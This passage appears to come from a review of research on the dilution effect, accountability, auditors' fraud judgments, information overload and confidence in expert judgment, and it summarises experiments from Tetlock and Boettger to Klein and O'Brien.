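Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this effect without lying. Suppose a company's product has a fault, and an inspector will order a recall once she is 95% sure of the fault. If the company adds true but irrelevant facts to its reports, and her belief returns to fifty-fifty after some of them, the company could keep selling the product for longer.

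Under the simulation's assumptions, the company would delay the inspector's conclusion without making it more likely to be wrong. After each reset, a reader needs as much evidence to get from 50% to 95% as she did at the start, and that evidence is about 26 times as likely to point to the truth as to the opposite. She and a reader who never resets would therefore both be wrong about 4% of the time. But the delay may be enough for the company if the inspector has a deadline or if doing nothing counts as approval.

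Resets also erase evidence in the sender's favor, so the tactic makes sense only for someone who expects the evidence to go against them. A reader who knows this may become suspicious when irrelevant facts appear.

The experiment did not test any of this, because a computer chose the clues at random, nobody gained from misleading the participants, and they had no reason to suspect that anyone would. Outside the experiment, a sender could choose the most distracting facts and put them immediately after the most damaging ones, which might make resets more common than they were in Siena. Readers could also ask why the sender had included the distracting facts, or stop reading that sender's reports.

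## Accountable judges and professional auditors

The volunteers in Siena had little to lose by falling back on 50%, and nobody asked them to explain why. Many people who judge evidence for a living are more accountable. An auditor who suspects fraud, for example, may have to justify the suspicion to a senior colleague, the client or a court. Auditors are also trained to recognize which facts matter. There is only weak evidence that either accountability or training protects against dilution, and in one well-known experiment accountability made it much worse.

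### Expecting an interview

Tetlock and Boettger designed their experiment mainly to test accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to others. The grade predictions described in earlier sections came from the half of their 160 undergraduates who answered anonymously, knowing that not even the experimenter could trace their answers to them. The other half learned, before reading any evidence, that researchers would interview them afterwards about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. They also signed a form allowing the researchers to record the interview.

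The study had 16 groups of ten students. The groups differed in whether they expected an interview, whether the diagnostic facts pointed to a high or low answer, and what further information they received. The direction of the facts made no reliable difference, so Tetlock and Boettger combined the two directions. Each figure below is the average distance from the neutral answer for 20 people, measured in grade points for Robert the student and in points on an 11-point scale for David, the psychotherapy patient who might be a child abuser.

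| Added to the diagnostic facts | Grades, anonymous | Grades, interview expected | Child abuse, anonymous | Child abuse, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contradictory facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| More facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details moved the accountable students' judgments 82% of the way back to neutral in both tasks, compared with 45% for grades and 38% for child abuse among the anonymous students.

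Accountability seems to have made students worse at separating useful information from useless information, though Tetlock and Boettger had considered that it might make them better. Accountable students who learned that Robert was cheerful and played tennis made predictions almost as close to average as those who learned that his study habits and his interest in his courses pointed in opposite directions. They treated facts with no bearing on his grades much like evidence against their first impression.

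Accountable students' predictions were too extreme by 0.27 grade points without the irrelevant details and too mild by 0.24 with them, compared with the rough Ohio State University estimate of 0.35 grade points from the average. Adding the details reversed the direction of their error but left its size about the same.

These results are less certain than the percentages suggest. Accountability increased the dilution of grade predictions by 0.25 grade points, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test statistic, runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.47. The child-abuse task isn't independent confirmation, because the same 160 students did both tasks. The later failure to replicate ordinary dilution in the grade task also makes it harder to rely on the finding that accountability magnifies dilution.

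### More than caution

People who expect to be questioned about their judgments might avoid bold answers. If so, the effect of accountability would reflect what the students were willing to say more than how they read the evidence.

Accountable students were no milder than anonymous ones when they had only the diagnostic facts. When they had several facts pointing the same way, they were more extreme than anonymous students and gave the most extreme answers in the experiment. For David, the difference was one point on the scale, 3.65 against 2.65. General caution doesn't fit these results, because it should pull every judgment towards the middle.

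A narrower kind of caution fits better. Perhaps irrelevant details make people unsure, and unsure people avoid bold answers when they expect to be questioned. Accountable students were somewhat less confident than anonymous ones (4.39 versus 4.71 for grades, and 4.42 versus 4.71 for child abuse). This could explain the extra dilution, but not why additional supporting evidence made accountable students bolder than anonymous ones.

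Tetlock and Boettger's explanation is that accountable people try to use all the information they have. To test it, they had two coders score the students' written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A sketch with a single theme, such as "this person does nothing but study", scores 1. People score higher if they consider different interpretations and connect them.

Accountability didn't affect the scores of students who read only about Robert's study hours (1.35 with an interview and 1.40 without). Among those who also read irrelevant details, the average rose from 1.50 without an interview to 2.10 with one. Students with more complex notes made milder predictions when the extra details were irrelevant (a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks). When the extra facts were supportive, they tended, if anything, to make more extreme predictions (correlations of 0.25 and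 0.23).

However, complexity explains only part of the effect. Among students who saw irrelevant details, the correlation between accountability and extremity weakened from −0.36 to −0.21 for grades and from −0.35 to −0.23 for child abuse when Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity. The extra dilution caused by accountability remained statistically reliable for grades but fell just short for child abuse. Complexity also explained little of the dilution among anonymous students, so some other process must have produced it. And because students weren't assigned to think in a complex way, some could have written more balanced notes because they already leaned towards a middling prediction.

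Considering more of the evidence can help when people would otherwise ignore relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger cite earlier experiments of this kind, in which accountability reduced people's reliance on first impressions in a legal case and made their confidence more realistic. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) therefore ask when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

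### Auditors looking for fraud

Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are fair, which includes judging how likely it is that somebody has falsified them. They can't avoid irrelevant material, because they use the same documents for several purposes. A fact that matters for one part of the audit may have nothing to do with fraud.

*A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) reviews the main experiments. The earliest is in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (Hackenbrack, 1992). Auditors read about an invented client and estimated how much its risk of fraud had changed. The case included facts that raised or lowered the risk, along with irrelevant work papers (the records of an audit) that were favourable, unfavourable or neutral. In a separate task, the auditors rated the diagnostic facts alone. They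 estimated smaller changes in risk when they also saw the irrelevant work papers.

When the diagnostic facts suggested a higher risk of fraud, favourable and unfavourable work papers both weakened the estimates more than neutral ones did. So irrelevant information that reflected badly on a client could make an auditor *less* suspicious of it. This would make sense if auditors compare the client with their picture of a fraudulent company, because any vivid mismatch would make the client seem less like one. It would be harder to explain if auditors were influenced by a good or bad general impression of the client, since unfavourable information should then make them more suspicious. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, note that Hackenbrack found no such difference when the diagnostic facts lowered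 the risk.

In *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, Hoffman and Patton (1997) gave each auditor six cases and asked how likely fraud was in each. Every case contained two strong signs of fraud, and some also included irrelevant facts, either favourable or unfavourable. One group expected to remain anonymous. The others knew they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors.

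Both groups gave lower estimates of fraud when a case included irrelevant facts. Accountability did not increase this reduction, but accountable auditors gave higher estimates overall. Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, also expected accountability to increase dilution but found no significant effect.

Auditors may have responded differently from the students because they knew what their audience wanted. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguish three ways people respond to having to justify themselves. People who know their audience's views and have not committed to a position tend to adopt those views. People who don't know their audience's views think harder and try to anticipate objections. People who have already taken a position look for ways to defend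 it. The students didn't know what their interviewer thought of Robert, but a junior auditor facing a panel of senior auditors could reasonably guess that the panel would forgive an unnecessary suspicion more easily than a missed fraud.

Auditors are also used to having their work reviewed, so they may still feel accountable during an experiment even when promised anonymity. Alternatively, the students' result may have been partly due to chance. The effect of accountability on auditors is also unsettled. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, tested accountability again and, unlike the two 1997 studies, found that it affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was.

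Higher estimates can hide dilution without removing it. Suppose an anonymous auditor puts the risk of fraud at 60% from the diagnostic facts alone and at 50% with irrelevant facts added, while an accountable auditor puts it at 70% and 60% (invented numbers). The accountable auditor's final estimate equals the anonymous auditor's undiluted one, but the irrelevant facts still lowered it by ten percentage points. Either auditor would find a client more suspicious if its file contained the same diagnostic facts and fewer irrelevant ones.

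### Less time and more experience

Glover asked auditors to judge the risk of a misstatement in accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company. They first judged eight short cases containing only diagnostic information, then a long case that repeated the diagnostic information from one of the short cases and surrounded it with irrelevant information about the client. Glover measured dilution as the difference between an auditor's judgments of the long case and the matching short case. Auditors who had less time showed less dilution.

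His explanation is that auditors in a hurry filter out whatever seems unimportant. That would agree with Kemmelmeier's finding that removing the irrelevant items prevents dilution, since auditors who never consider an irrelevant fact don't have to decide how much weight to give it.

But filtering works only if the auditor already knows what is important. Perry describes an experiment by Braun (2000) in which auditors had to record evidence of possible errors in a client's inventory and could also notice signs of fraud. Time pressure did not affect how well they did the inventory task, but it made them worse at noticing the signs of fraud. In Glover's task, by contrast, the auditors knew which risk they were judging and had just practised on eight short cases. An auditor who doesn't yet know that fraud is the issue may filter out a fact that would have revealed it, an error caused by overload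 rather than dilution.

Most of the other studies Perry reviews found that time pressure made auditors less effective. Pietsch and Messier (2017) describe it as one of the main reasons auditors approve work too early or fail to test every item in a sample. A moderate deadline may therefore reduce dilution but cause worse problems.

Perry gave an adapted version of Glover's task to 149 auditors and other accounting professionals. Irrelevant information lowered their estimates for high-risk clients and raised them for low-risk ones. Perry also varied workload and whether participants saw excerpts from official auditing standards. Dilution tended to be larger with a heavy workload and smaller with the excerpts, but neither difference was consistently reliable.

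*The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence* (Shelton, 1999) provides the best evidence that expertise protects people from the dilution effect. Auditors judged whether the same company could stay in business. Some read only relevant information, while others also read irrelevant information. Irrelevant information diluted the judgments of audit seniors, who typically have a few years' experience, but did not significantly change those of managers and partners.

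A result that isn't statistically significant does not rule out a smaller effect among the experienced auditors. The comparison also can't show whether auditors learned to ignore irrelevant facts or whether those who were always good at it were more likely to become partners. Still, years of seeing which companies fail would plausibly teach people which facts to ignore.

Even if partners are immune to the dilution effect, it may still influence a firm's fraud risk assessments. Wood (2012), in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, reports that seniors commonly prepare the first assessment of fraud risk, which managers and partners then review. If a partner reads only the senior's conclusion, irrelevant facts may already have weakened that judgment, and even an experienced partner can't recover the evidence it leaves out.

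### When a checklist makes things worse

Wood tested whether a checklist of warning signs would keep inexperienced auditors focused on what matters, and found that irrelevant facts lowered estimates of fraud risk more among auditors who had the checklist than among those who didn't. The participants were 140 audit seniors from four large firms, with an average of 38 months' experience. They judged the risk of fraud at an invented publisher of college textbooks. Some saw only relevant facts, others saw a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones, and some had the checklist to complete.

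Wood's explanation is that the checklist gives auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company. The checklist lists warning signs of fraud but doesn't state that most other facts are irrelevant, so a senior may count every unlisted feature of the client as a mismatch. For example, a client's schedule of paid staff holidays has nothing to do with fraud, but because it isn't on the list, it may make the client look less like a fraudulent company.

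Eilifsen and colleagues had some participants estimate the likelihood of management fraud as a probability and others as a frequency, meaning how many companies out of a group would be fraudulent. Their analysis covers 108 graduate auditing students in Norway, 70 of whom were practising auditors. Participants read about clients with three warning signs and made an estimate. They then read three more facts, which were all favourable, all unfavourable or all neutral, and estimated again.

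The extra facts lowered estimates by an average of 10.2 percentage points when people used probabilities and 3.8 when they used frequencies. Most of this gap came from favourable facts, which lowered estimates by 25.4 points with probabilities and 8.3 with frequencies. Eilifsen and colleagues consider this important because someone committing fraud is likely to offer auditors favourable information.

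The instructions may have suggested to the auditors that their estimates should change, because they emphasized that the clients had the new characteristics "IN ADDITION" to the earlier ones and then asked for another estimate. The auditors also disagreed about which facts were relevant. Before the experiment, seven experienced audit managers had sorted 41 possible factors and agreed unanimously on only five as signs of fraud. The researchers later excluded 58 participants who thought at least one of the three warning signs did not indicate fraud. Among the 63 people who classified every fact as intended, the average signed change in estimates no longer differed reliably between probabilities and frequencies, though the average size of the change, ignoring direction, still did.

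The lower estimates may not have been worse, either. Only 1% of clients in the case were fraudulent, and the researchers used a Bayesian benchmark of about 8% for the first estimate. Participants using probabilities missed it by an average of 54 points. An estimate can't be more than 8 points below 8%, so most of them must have been far too high, and favourable facts that lowered their estimates by 25 points would have moved them closer. The right answer was probably higher than 8%, though, because the benchmark comes from an earlier version of the case without the three warning signs.

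### From invented clients to real ones

Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, use archival data to extend the dilution effect from the laboratory to the field. Such data come from judgments that had real consequences, unlike judgments about invented companies. But in an experiment, researchers can give one auditor the irrelevant facts and withhold them from another, whereas each real client has only one file. If auditors rate clients with many irrelevant facts as less extreme, those clients may actually be less extreme, perhaps because a large, ordinary company produces more paperwork of every kind. Field data can therefore show whether a pattern like dilution occurs in practice, but experiments are better at establishing what causes it.

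Most audit research on irrelevant information dates from the 1990s, and some later work examines related problems. Lambert and Peytcheva (2020), in *When Is the Averaging Effect Present in Auditor Judgments?*, study sets of relevant evidence that all point the same way. If auditors average the items, the set may seem weaker than its strongest item alone.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

An auditor who gives a lower estimate of fraud may have read the evidence correctly but be thinking of the consequences of a false accusation, which can offend a client and lead to weeks of unnecessary work. On this view, the apparent dilution is a sensible response to those risks.

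Costs are a good reason to act differently, but not to believe something different. Suppose p is the probability of fraud, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a fraud. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Raising it is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an auditor should raise the alarm whenever the probability of fraud is above 10%. An auditor who believes it is 15% should raise the alarm. If the client is so important that a false alarm is four times as bad as before, the threshold rises to about 31%, and the same auditor should stay silent but still report a probability of 15%. An irrelevant fact changes neither the probability nor the threshold. If it lowers the auditor's estimate from 15% to 8%, the auditor will wrongly stay silent when the threshold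 is 10%.

Concern about the consequences of a wrong estimate might affect the probabilities auditors give, but it doesn't explain the experimental results well. Wood points out that an audit firm that underestimates fraud risk may face lawsuits and heavy losses, which should push estimates up. Accountable auditors in Hoffman and Patton's study did give higher estimates, but the irrelevant facts still lowered them.

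Dilution also makes both high and low estimates less extreme. When the file contained irrelevant facts, Perry's participants lowered their estimates for high-risk clients and raised them for low-risk ones. Fear of making a false accusation should lower both, and fear of missing a fraud should raise both. A general dislike of extreme answers could move both towards the middle, but it should do so even without irrelevant facts.

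The objection is most convincing for favourable facts. Learning that a client is well run and widely respected may make a false accusation seem more damaging, even if it says nothing about fraud. Eilifsen and colleagues found the largest reductions with such facts. However, Hoffman and Patton found that unfavourable irrelevant facts diluted estimates as much as favourable ones, and it is hard to see why unfavourable facts would make an auditor more afraid of accusing a client. Asking auditors separately for a probability and for the amount of extra testing they would order could help to distinguish dilution from concern about a false accusation. If favourable facts reduced the testing but not the probability, that concern would be the better explanation.

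### Having to defend an alarm

Someone deciding whether to raise an alarm often expects to have to justify her decision. If she doesn't know what her audience thinks, she is in much the same position as Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students. She may go through every fact in the file in case somebody asks about it, and read meaning into irrelevant ones. This feels responsible, but it may make her less willing to act on the one fact that matters.

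If she does know what her audience thinks, its preferences may matter more than the irrelevant facts. She has reason to be more suspicious if a panel fears missed frauds, and to keep quiet if her manager complains about false alarms. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, where accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information their key constituencies would accept over the most accurate information. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns that accountability can also make people defensive and averse to risk. It lists distraction by weakly diagnostic cues as another danger, but it cites Tetlock and Boettger's experiment for this, so the warning isn't further evidence.

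In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that the effects of accountability depend on who must answer to whom, for what and under which rules. What people must answer for seems especially important here. Many organizations require people to justify raising an alarm but not letting a report pass. Someone whose judgment has become less extreme can therefore stay silent without explaining why the decisive fact wasn't enough. Asking for reasons in both cases would at least remove this advantage of staying silent, although no dilution experiment has tested whether it would lead to better decisions.

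The students' results also suggest that a person with a single decisive fact is the most vulnerable to dilution. Accountable students made milder judgments when they received irrelevant details, but firmer ones when they received more facts that pointed the same way. Before defending an alarm, a person with only one relevant fact would probably do better to look for a second than to prepare an answer about every irrelevant one.

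## Information overload in managers and experts

Unlike most participants in the dilution experiments, people who make decisions at work often don't have time to read everything in front of them. A credit officer may have to review a dozen loan applications in an afternoon, each with accounts, notes to the accounts and letters from the borrower. She may approve a loan because she never reached the fact in the file that should have ruled it out.

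Roetzel reviews research on information overload in fields as different as accounting, health management and marketing. Some researchers, such as Speier, Valacich and Vessey, define overload by how much information a person can process, while Schick, Gordon and Haka defined it in 1990 by the time available. By the second definition, the same file can overload someone who has ten minutes to read it but not someone who has an hour.

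Suppose the credit officer has ten minutes for a file of 40 facts and needs ten seconds to consider each one. She finishes in under seven minutes. A file of 120 facts would take her twenty minutes, so she has to read only half of it, spend half as long on each fact, or do some of both. She will probably check a few places she knows are useful, filter out whatever seems unimportant and skim the rest. If she read half of the facts at random, she would have a 50% chance of reading the decisive one. Filtering increases that chance if the fact looks important, but greatly reduces it if the fact is in a note under a dull heading.

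Overload therefore begins to harm judgment at a different point than dilution does. Adding five irrelevant facts to the short file doesn't reduce the officer's chance of reading the decisive fact, because she has time to spare. In the long file, they lower that chance from 50% to 48%. In dilution, if people average what they read, the first few irrelevant facts weaken a judgment most and later ones have little further effect.

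### The inverted U

The best-known theory of overload comes from *Human Information Processing*, a 1967 book by Schroder, Driver and Streufert. They argued that as people's surroundings become more complex, they process information better up to a point and then worse, which makes an upside-down U on a graph. Researchers in management and accounting adapted the theory to claim that decisions first improve and then get worse as people receive more information.

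The curve comes from an experiment that Streufert and Schroder published in 1965. They formed groups from people who scored either very high or very low on tests of abstract thinking. The groups played a tactical game about the invasion of an island and received different amounts of information. The researchers counted how many of each group's decisions were based on one another, which they called integration. As the amount of information increased, integration rose and then fell. The abstract thinkers integrated more, but both kinds of group peaked at the same amount of information.

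But a group can link its decisions elaborately and still lose the island. Integration describes how people use information, and even perfect integration can't improve a decision if the added facts predict nothing.

In 1996, Iselin drew separate curves for relevant and irrelevant information. Relevant facts reduce uncertainty, but each one also uses some of the reader's limited capacity, so adding more can do more harm than good. Irrelevant facts don't reduce uncertainty, and the reader has to spend effort filtering them out, so he expected decisions to get worse from the first one. This conflicts with the simple picture of the credit officer, in which irrelevant facts are harmless until time runs out. Which view is closer to the truth probably depends on how obvious the irrelevance is, since a reader can skip a page headed "Office parking" with almost no effort.

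Some later experiments have found an inverted U, others a steady decline, and others no change. The theory can explain all three, since an experiment might cover both sides of the peak, only the far side, or too narrow a range to show a change. This makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers say beforehand where the peak should be.

### Shoppers and lucky guesses

Jacoby, Speller and Kohn tested the idea on consumers in two papers in 1974. They asked people to choose among brands of products such as laundry detergent and rice, and varied both the number of brands and the number of facts about each. They had also asked what each person wanted from the product, to work out which brand suited that person best. People with more information felt more satisfied and more confident, but beyond a certain amount they chose the best brand less often.

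Critics including Russo, Summers and Wilkie soon pointed out a problem with this measure. Jacoby and his colleagues calculated the total amount of information by multiplying the number of brands by the number of facts about each. Adding brands increases the total, but it also makes a lucky guess less likely. Someone choosing at random picks the best of 4 brands 25% of the time, but the best of 16 only about 6% of the time. In a hypothetical example, shoppers choose correctly 40% of the time with 4 brands and 20% of the time with 16. Their success rate halves, but relative to chance it doubles, from 1.6 to 3.2 times the rate expected from guessing.

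Once the critics separated the two, more facts about each brand often seemed to help. Russo called his reply "More Information Is Better".

In 1982, Malhotra tested larger amounts of information by asking participants to choose among 5 to 25 houses, each described by 5 to 25 facts. He found signs of overload when there were 10 or more houses or 15 or more facts about each. So overload seems to be real, but it may begin well beyond the amounts of information that shoppers usually consider.

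Jacoby concluded in 1984 that consumers can be overloaded but generally won't be, because they stop after looking at a small part of the available information. Stopping early can keep shoppers from becoming confused, but they may still miss a fact that ought to change their minds.

### Managers and failing companies

O'Reilly's *Individuals and Information Overload in Organizations* (1980) similarly found that decision makers who reported having too much information tended to be more satisfied but to perform worse than those who reported having too little. This was a correlation, so the overload may not have caused the poor performance. Someone who works slowly or has trouble setting priorities would also be more likely to feel overloaded. But the result suggests that satisfaction is a bad guide to whether a manager is getting the right amount of information.

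Experiments avoid this difficulty by controlling what information people receive. Iselin's 1988 experiment distinguished the number of cues from their variety, using a task with a definite method for reaching the correct answer. Adding operating profit to a table of sales figures introduces a new kind of information, and the reader has to work out how it relates to sales. Another year of sales also makes the table longer, but it fits into a pattern the reader already has.

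Iselin also compared students with people who had practical experience of making decisions, and the experienced participants sometimes finished faster. In accounting experiments generally, people take longer when they receive more cues or more varied ones, but with practice they get faster and tend to become more accurate. An amount of information that overloads a beginner may therefore suit the same person after some practice.

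Many other experiments ask people to predict which companies will fail. Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, gave participants up to eight financial cues about each company. They used statistical regression to estimate how much each cue influenced a person's judgments, and counted a cue as used if its influence was reliable. Some participants used more cues each time they received more, but others used fewer when the number rose from six to eight, without realizing it.

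The fall in cue use within the overloaded group is partly a product of the method, because Chewning and Harrell sorted participants by how many cues they used. Agreement among participants also changed differently in the two groups as the number of cues rose, which is more informative. The researchers used agreement as a substitute for accuracy because the companies were invented and had no real outcomes. They invented the companies because they needed unrelated cues to measure each cue's influence separately, and the figures of real companies are usually related.

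Regression also doesn't show whether a person missed a cue or read it and discounted it. Suppose a person gives equal weight to every cue and to a neutral starting impression, then averages them. Each cue supplies one-seventh of the judgment when there are six cues and one-ninth when there are eight. A cue that barely counted as used among six may fall below the threshold among eight, even if the person read it just as carefully. Apparent overload in such an experiment could therefore be partly a result of averaging.

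Tracking which items people open gives a clearer answer. Shields (1983) tracked this with performance reports, and Swain and Haka (2000) with investment proposals. In Shields's experiment, people looked at more items when more were available, but at a smaller share of them. Swain and Haka also found that the share fell. Dilution can't explain why people ignored the items they didn't open. Opened items are harder to interpret, since a person may have only glanced at them.

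### Does accuracy fall?

*Information dimension, information overload and decision quality* (Hwang and Lin, 1999) combined 31 experiments from 18 studies of bankruptcy prediction. It separated varied information from repeated information, much as Iselin had, and found that either could make predictions less accurate. The result for repetition matters because repeated facts are often relevant. A company's debt may be true and useful information, but reading about it three times may leave less time for other facts.

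Lin and Hwang (2000), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of task properties on business failure prediction*, note that accuracy in such experiments ranged from 41% to 93%. They analysed 33 experimental results and found that every task property they examined affected accuracy. Comparing a study with few cues to one with many might therefore mean comparing an easy set of companies with a hard one, so comparisons within a single experiment are safer.

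In some of those comparisons, the benefit of extra information levels off. In Casey's 1980 experiment, people predicted failures better when they received balance sheets and income statements as well as financial ratios, but the notes to the accounts brought no further improvement. Results conflict on the effect of adding cues that largely duplicate existing ones. Accuracy rose in Belkaoui's 1984 experiment and fell in Rakoto's 2005 experiment. Belkaoui added a few more ratios and Rakoto added whole financial statements, so the amount of reading may explain the difference.

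Breaking a total into its parts also gives managers more figures to read, but it does not consistently make their judgments less accurate. A manager who sees sales for each of four regions, rather than only the national total, may notice that sales in one region have collapsed, which the total could hide.

Accounting experiments published up to 2023 provide stronger evidence that people use a smaller share of the information as they receive more of it than that their judgments become less accurate. Five studies found that the share declined. Accuracy also tends to fall once the number of cues passes a certain point, but there are exceptions, and that point varies between experiments.

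### Recent experiments

Hioki and colleagues (2020) gave people scorecards that combined financial measures with non-financial ones, such as staff training. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard tried to use the non-financial measures, while the rest concentrated on the financial ones. The first group's effort let them handle more information, but when there was too much, they also failed to use the non-financial measures.

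Roetzel and two colleagues studied people's tendency to keep investing in a project that is going badly. In their 2020 experiment, more information at first made people less inclined to persist, but beyond a certain amount it made them more so. This fits the inverted U, in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then worsens them. It should worry managers because overloaded people are more likely to carry on with what they were already doing, rather than just choosing at random.

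Outside accounting, *Less is more* (2023) tested how people use cause-and-effect diagrams to make everyday choices, such as those about health. People chose better when the diagram showed only the information relevant to the choice, or highlighted that information. Even a little extra information made their decisions worse, and people who sought out the most complex diagram did poorly.

A few extra arrows on a diagram are unlikely to make anyone run out of time. The participants may instead have followed the wrong path through the diagram, or given some weight to a cause that didn't matter. This is closer to distraction than to overload in Schick, Gordon and Haka's sense, and it fits Iselin's idea that irrelevant facts do harm from the start.

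People are also poor at noticing when they have too much information, so asking them whether they can cope is not much of a safeguard. In a 2012 experiment by Hirsch and Volnhals, people felt more overloaded when the amount of information rose from too little to the right amount, but the feeling did not rise significantly further when they got too much. Stocks and Tuttle found in 1998 that people given more cues believed they were using more, but they actually used a smaller share of the cues they had.

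### More information, more confidence

In two older studies of experts, participants became more confident as they received more information, although their answers hardly improved.

In a 1965 experiment, republished as *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (Oskamp, 2013), Oskamp tested the clinical judgment of 32 people: 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates. They read about the life of a real man, Joseph Kidd, in four stages: a brief description, his childhood, his years at school and college, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each stage they answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

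| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 26.0% | 23.0% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Average confidence | 33.2% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 52.8% |

Guessing would have given 20% accuracy. By the end, the judges expected to have about 13 answers right but had 7. The whole file had raised their actual score by less than half a question and the score they expected by five questions.

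They also became less willing to change their minds, changing about 13 of their 25 answers after the second stage and about 8 after the fourth. Someone who has chosen an answer may read the next part of a man's life story as further support for it, especially since a life story can support many different answers.

The experiment used a single case and one set of questions, so it can't show how accurate clinicians usually are. Kidd may have been an unusually puzzling man. The later chapters may also have contained little that helped answer the questions, so accuracy could not have risen. But that would make the growing confidence harder to justify.

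A later and much larger body of evidence also shows a weak link between confidence and accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians, published between 1970 and 2011, and found a correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). The correlation was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did.

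Slovic reported the other study, of horse-race handicappers, in 1973. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces an extract in which Slovic explains that he was interested in the stress caused by information overload rather than in racing, and that he expected the results to apply to other skilled judgments.

In *Additional information*, Collins describes how eight experienced handicappers chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they would most like to have from a list of 88 about horses and their races. They then predicted the first five horses in a series of past races, once with each amount of information. Slovic had removed anything that would let them recognize the races.

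On average, they picked the winner about 17% of the time with either 5 or 40 variables, but their confidence rose from just under 20% to more than 30%. Their confidence was therefore about right with 5 variables and nearly twice what it should have been with 40. Of the eight, two became more accurate with more variables, three became less accurate and three stayed the same.

Each handicapper chose the order of the variables and put the most useful ones first. The sixth variable was therefore probably less informative than the fifth, and by the thirtieth he may have been adding facts that mostly repeated earlier ones. For example, a horse's last finishing time and its speed in its last race are nearly the same fact. Someone who counts them as separate evidence will become too confident, even if they interpret each one correctly.

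### Why confidence sometimes falls instead

In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, by contrast, students who received irrelevant or contradictory details were less confident than the others. Extra information made people surer in one experiment and less sure in another, so something other than the amount must affect confidence.

The most obvious difference is how relevant the information seemed. The handicappers asked for every variable they received, and Kidd's childhood sounds like something a psychologist should know about, but Robert's tennis doesn't sound useful for predicting his grades. People may gain confidence from information that looks relevant, whether or not it helps them, and lose confidence when they can't see how a detail bears on the question. Fein and Hilton's pseudorelevant facts would be a useful test, because they resemble the details in a case history but don't help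 answer the question.

The experiments also differ in whether people commit to an answer before the end. Oskamp's judges gave an answer after every stage, and each new stage gave them another chance to defend it. Tetlock and Boettger's students read everything about Robert and then made one prediction, so they had no earlier answer to defend. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group of judges the whole Kidd file at once. If that group were less confident than judges who read it in stages, commitment would be part of the cause.

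Confidence also means slightly different things in these studies. A milder prediction is not necessarily a less confident one, since a handicapper can be certain that a horse will finish third, and a student can be certain that Robert's grades are average. The answers to Oskamp's multiple-choice questions also had no neutral point to move towards.

Adding cues does not always raise confidence, and it had no effect in most accounting experiments that measured confidence. Participants in those experiments usually received figures about companies they had no connection with, and none were asked to form a picture of a person over four chapters. Confidence may grow most when people can make the material into a story.

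Errors from overload may also be harder for colleagues to catch than errors from dilution. An overloaded expert who has missed the decisive fact may be confident, which gives others no obvious reason to check, whereas someone with a diluted judgment may hesitate and prompt a colleague to ask why.

### Stopping before the end

Readers often stop reading long before they run out of time. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) compared how much information people expected to need with how much they used. In the first of seven studies, 207 participants saw small versions of 40 similar paintings and one at full size. Half then predicted that they would have to view 16.3 paintings, on average, before knowing whether they liked the style. The others viewed the paintings one at a time and made up their minds after 3.5 on average.

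Boredom doesn't explain the difference well, since the viewers knew they would have to look at all 40 paintings no matter when they decided. Unexpected content doesn't explain it well either, because the viewers found the paintings no more surprising than the predictors had expected.

The gap was smaller but still clear in judgments of people. Participants who imagined a run of bad behaviour or poor results thought they would need 5.3 instances before reaching a negative verdict, but those who saw the instances one by one needed 3.5. For positive verdicts, the figures were 5.5 and 3.4.

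Klein and O'Brien asked 124 business students to apply for a fictional management job by writing exactly as many essays about their experience as a hiring manager would want to read. The students knew that writing too few or too many would lose them the job. They wrote 3.8 essays on average, but real hiring managers, who could ask for more essays than the student had written, needed only 2.1 to form an impression. A student's best example would usually have had no effect on that impression if it came in the fourth essay.

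Holzmeister and colleagues repeated the painting study in 2024 with 214 participants, as part of a project in which only 14 of 26 experiments replicated. FORRT's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, an entry in an online record of replications, confirms that the painting study was one of the 14. It is therefore better supported than the grade-prediction experiment, although the replication tested only paintings, not hiring.

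Stopping early usually did no harm in these studies because the remaining items were much like the first ones. In one study, participants guessed the winners of 20 US Senate elections from photographs of the candidates and earned money for correct guesses. Those who looked for five seconds did no better than those who looked for one, but when longer viewing cost part of their winnings, 60% still paid for it.

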